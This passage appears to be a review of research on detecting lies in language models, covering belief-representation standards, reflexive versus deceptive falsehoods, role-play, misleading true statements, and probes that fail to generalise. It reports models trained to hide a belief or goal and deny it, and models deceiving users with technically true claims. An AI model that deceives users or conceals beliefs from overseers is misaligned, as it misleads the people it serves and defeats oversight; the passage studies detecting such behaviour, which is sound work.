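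Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle doesn't believe these forecasts, because he invests according to his own. Jayabahu likewise claims only that the secret bit remained decodable, not that the model believed or used it.

The best reply comes from the same two philosophers. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next token can't have beliefs. An investor may care only about profit, yet needs beliefs about companies to make one. Whether language models track truth as a means to good prediction is, in their view, largely an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each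 a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic and survives rewording, so that believing a statement goes with disbelieving its negation.
- **Uniformity.** The same method reads it in different subject areas.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to determine its output.

The accuracy requirement applies to the representation as a whole, so it doesn't rule out implanted false beliefs. A representation that is right about cities and chemistry can still register a false belief about cakes. Interventions test whether the model uses the representation, and some earlier results do well on this requirement. Replacing a represented belief about a traveller's preferences, for example, changed the flight recommendations in roughly the right cases. The evidence for uniformity looks weaker, since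 probes fitted on plain facts mostly missed sycophantic lies. Herrmann and Levinstein set no requirement for how beliefs should carry over when training changes the weights, so their standards don't settle how to compare a model's beliefs before and after fine-tuning.

### Reflexes and roles

A model can also say something false without any belief behind it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the answer as a reflex, without representing that it is saying something false.

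*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares reflexes that look like deception to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be reasoning about what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One can test this by changing what the owner believes and watching whether the dog adapts. Similarly, a model that gives the wrong oven temperature of 450°F only to users who can't check it is more likely to be deceptive than one that gives it to everyone, including a user who has just quoted the right recipe.

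Role-play is harder to classify because a prompt can change what a model treats as true during a conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes it tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

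A model can also mislead with a statement it believes, which leaves no gap between representation and answer. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that aren't false. For example, a model could say that many bakers own ovens that reach 450°F and let the user draw the wrong conclusion.

### What lie detectors pick up

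These ambiguities affect the labels used to train lie detectors. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. As in MASK, they recorded the models' answers under neutral conditions, then applied pressure and looked for contradictions. When a stronger model reviewed the candidate examples, about a quarter of the labels changed.

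The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA to answer whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples per run. On the types of lie in the training data, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Training on denials of one ability helped to detect denials of another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each type of lie looks like on the surface. (A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.)

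Hopkins and colleagues offer innocent explanations for some of the supposed lies. In one setting, a star beside an option led the model to choose it, but the model justified its choice without mentioning the star. It may have had no access to the real cause. In other cases, the model may have answered by reflex, or its role may have changed its belief. The rate of lying also depends heavily on the choice of settings. gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% on MASK but lied in 41.7% of cases in their settings.

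Cooney and colleagues tried to ensure that their models believed the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The models mentioned this belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. They also used it in new tasks, for instance by choosing feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, which is close to the criterion of generality.

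Detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The score below is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.50 is chance:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" still scored 0.85 when the model's secret about the user came from a prompt rather than from training, so fine-tuning itself probably made this lie harder to detect. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model holds a belief contrary to its answer is already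 a form of lie detection. Any test set is therefore limited to lies that some method can detect.

Newer results show that poor generalisation is not inevitable. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts, most of them labelled using contradictions within the conversation. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and many token positions. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, although the visible transcripts had the same structure. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that any competent model believes well-known facts, which is reasonable for an ordinary model but unsafe for one that has just been trained on the opposite claim.

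An informal pilot experiment from August 2026 tested a detector on such a model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using a tool that translates internal activity into words. The detector's conflict signal measured how strongly a relevant word was active inside the model when the answer didn't express it. For names, the signal separated 95 politically sensitive questions from matched controls with an AUC of 0.97. For example, one sensitive question asked whether Taiwan is a sovereign, independent country, and its control asked the same about Iceland. But questions about China that no guideline covered already produced 89% of the signal, so it mostly detected the topic. Because it measured how active a word was, it also couldn't distinguish one view of Taiwan's status from another.

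The experimenter then fine-tuned the model on 17,439 answers that complied with the guidelines, expecting the conflict to fall as the model came to believe them. Compliance rose from 68% to 93.5%, but the conflict signal also rose, to 130% of its original level for relevant words and 115% for irrelevant ones. The experiment used one model, one run per condition and no separate test of belief, so the rise could mean that the old view survived or that fine-tuning had disturbed the measurement.

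### When no true belief survives

A detector that looks for a surviving true belief would still miss some false answers, even with a better probe or better training data. Suppose two models both say 450°F when the correct answer is 350°F. The first still represents 350°F as true, while the second now represents 450°F as true. The detector flags only the first, because the second model's answer matches its belief.

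This is the correct result for a lie detector, because the second model isn't lying. But that model's users still get the wrong temperature, and the model may use it in more places. A lie detector can therefore miss a falsehood that a model learned from a coherent false story, even if it would catch the same falsehood from a model trained on instructed lies. Checking the answers against the facts catches both models' errors but doesn't show which model is lying. Running the same truth probe on checkpoints from before and after training could reveal that the second model's belief has changed, but only for claims that someone thought to test.
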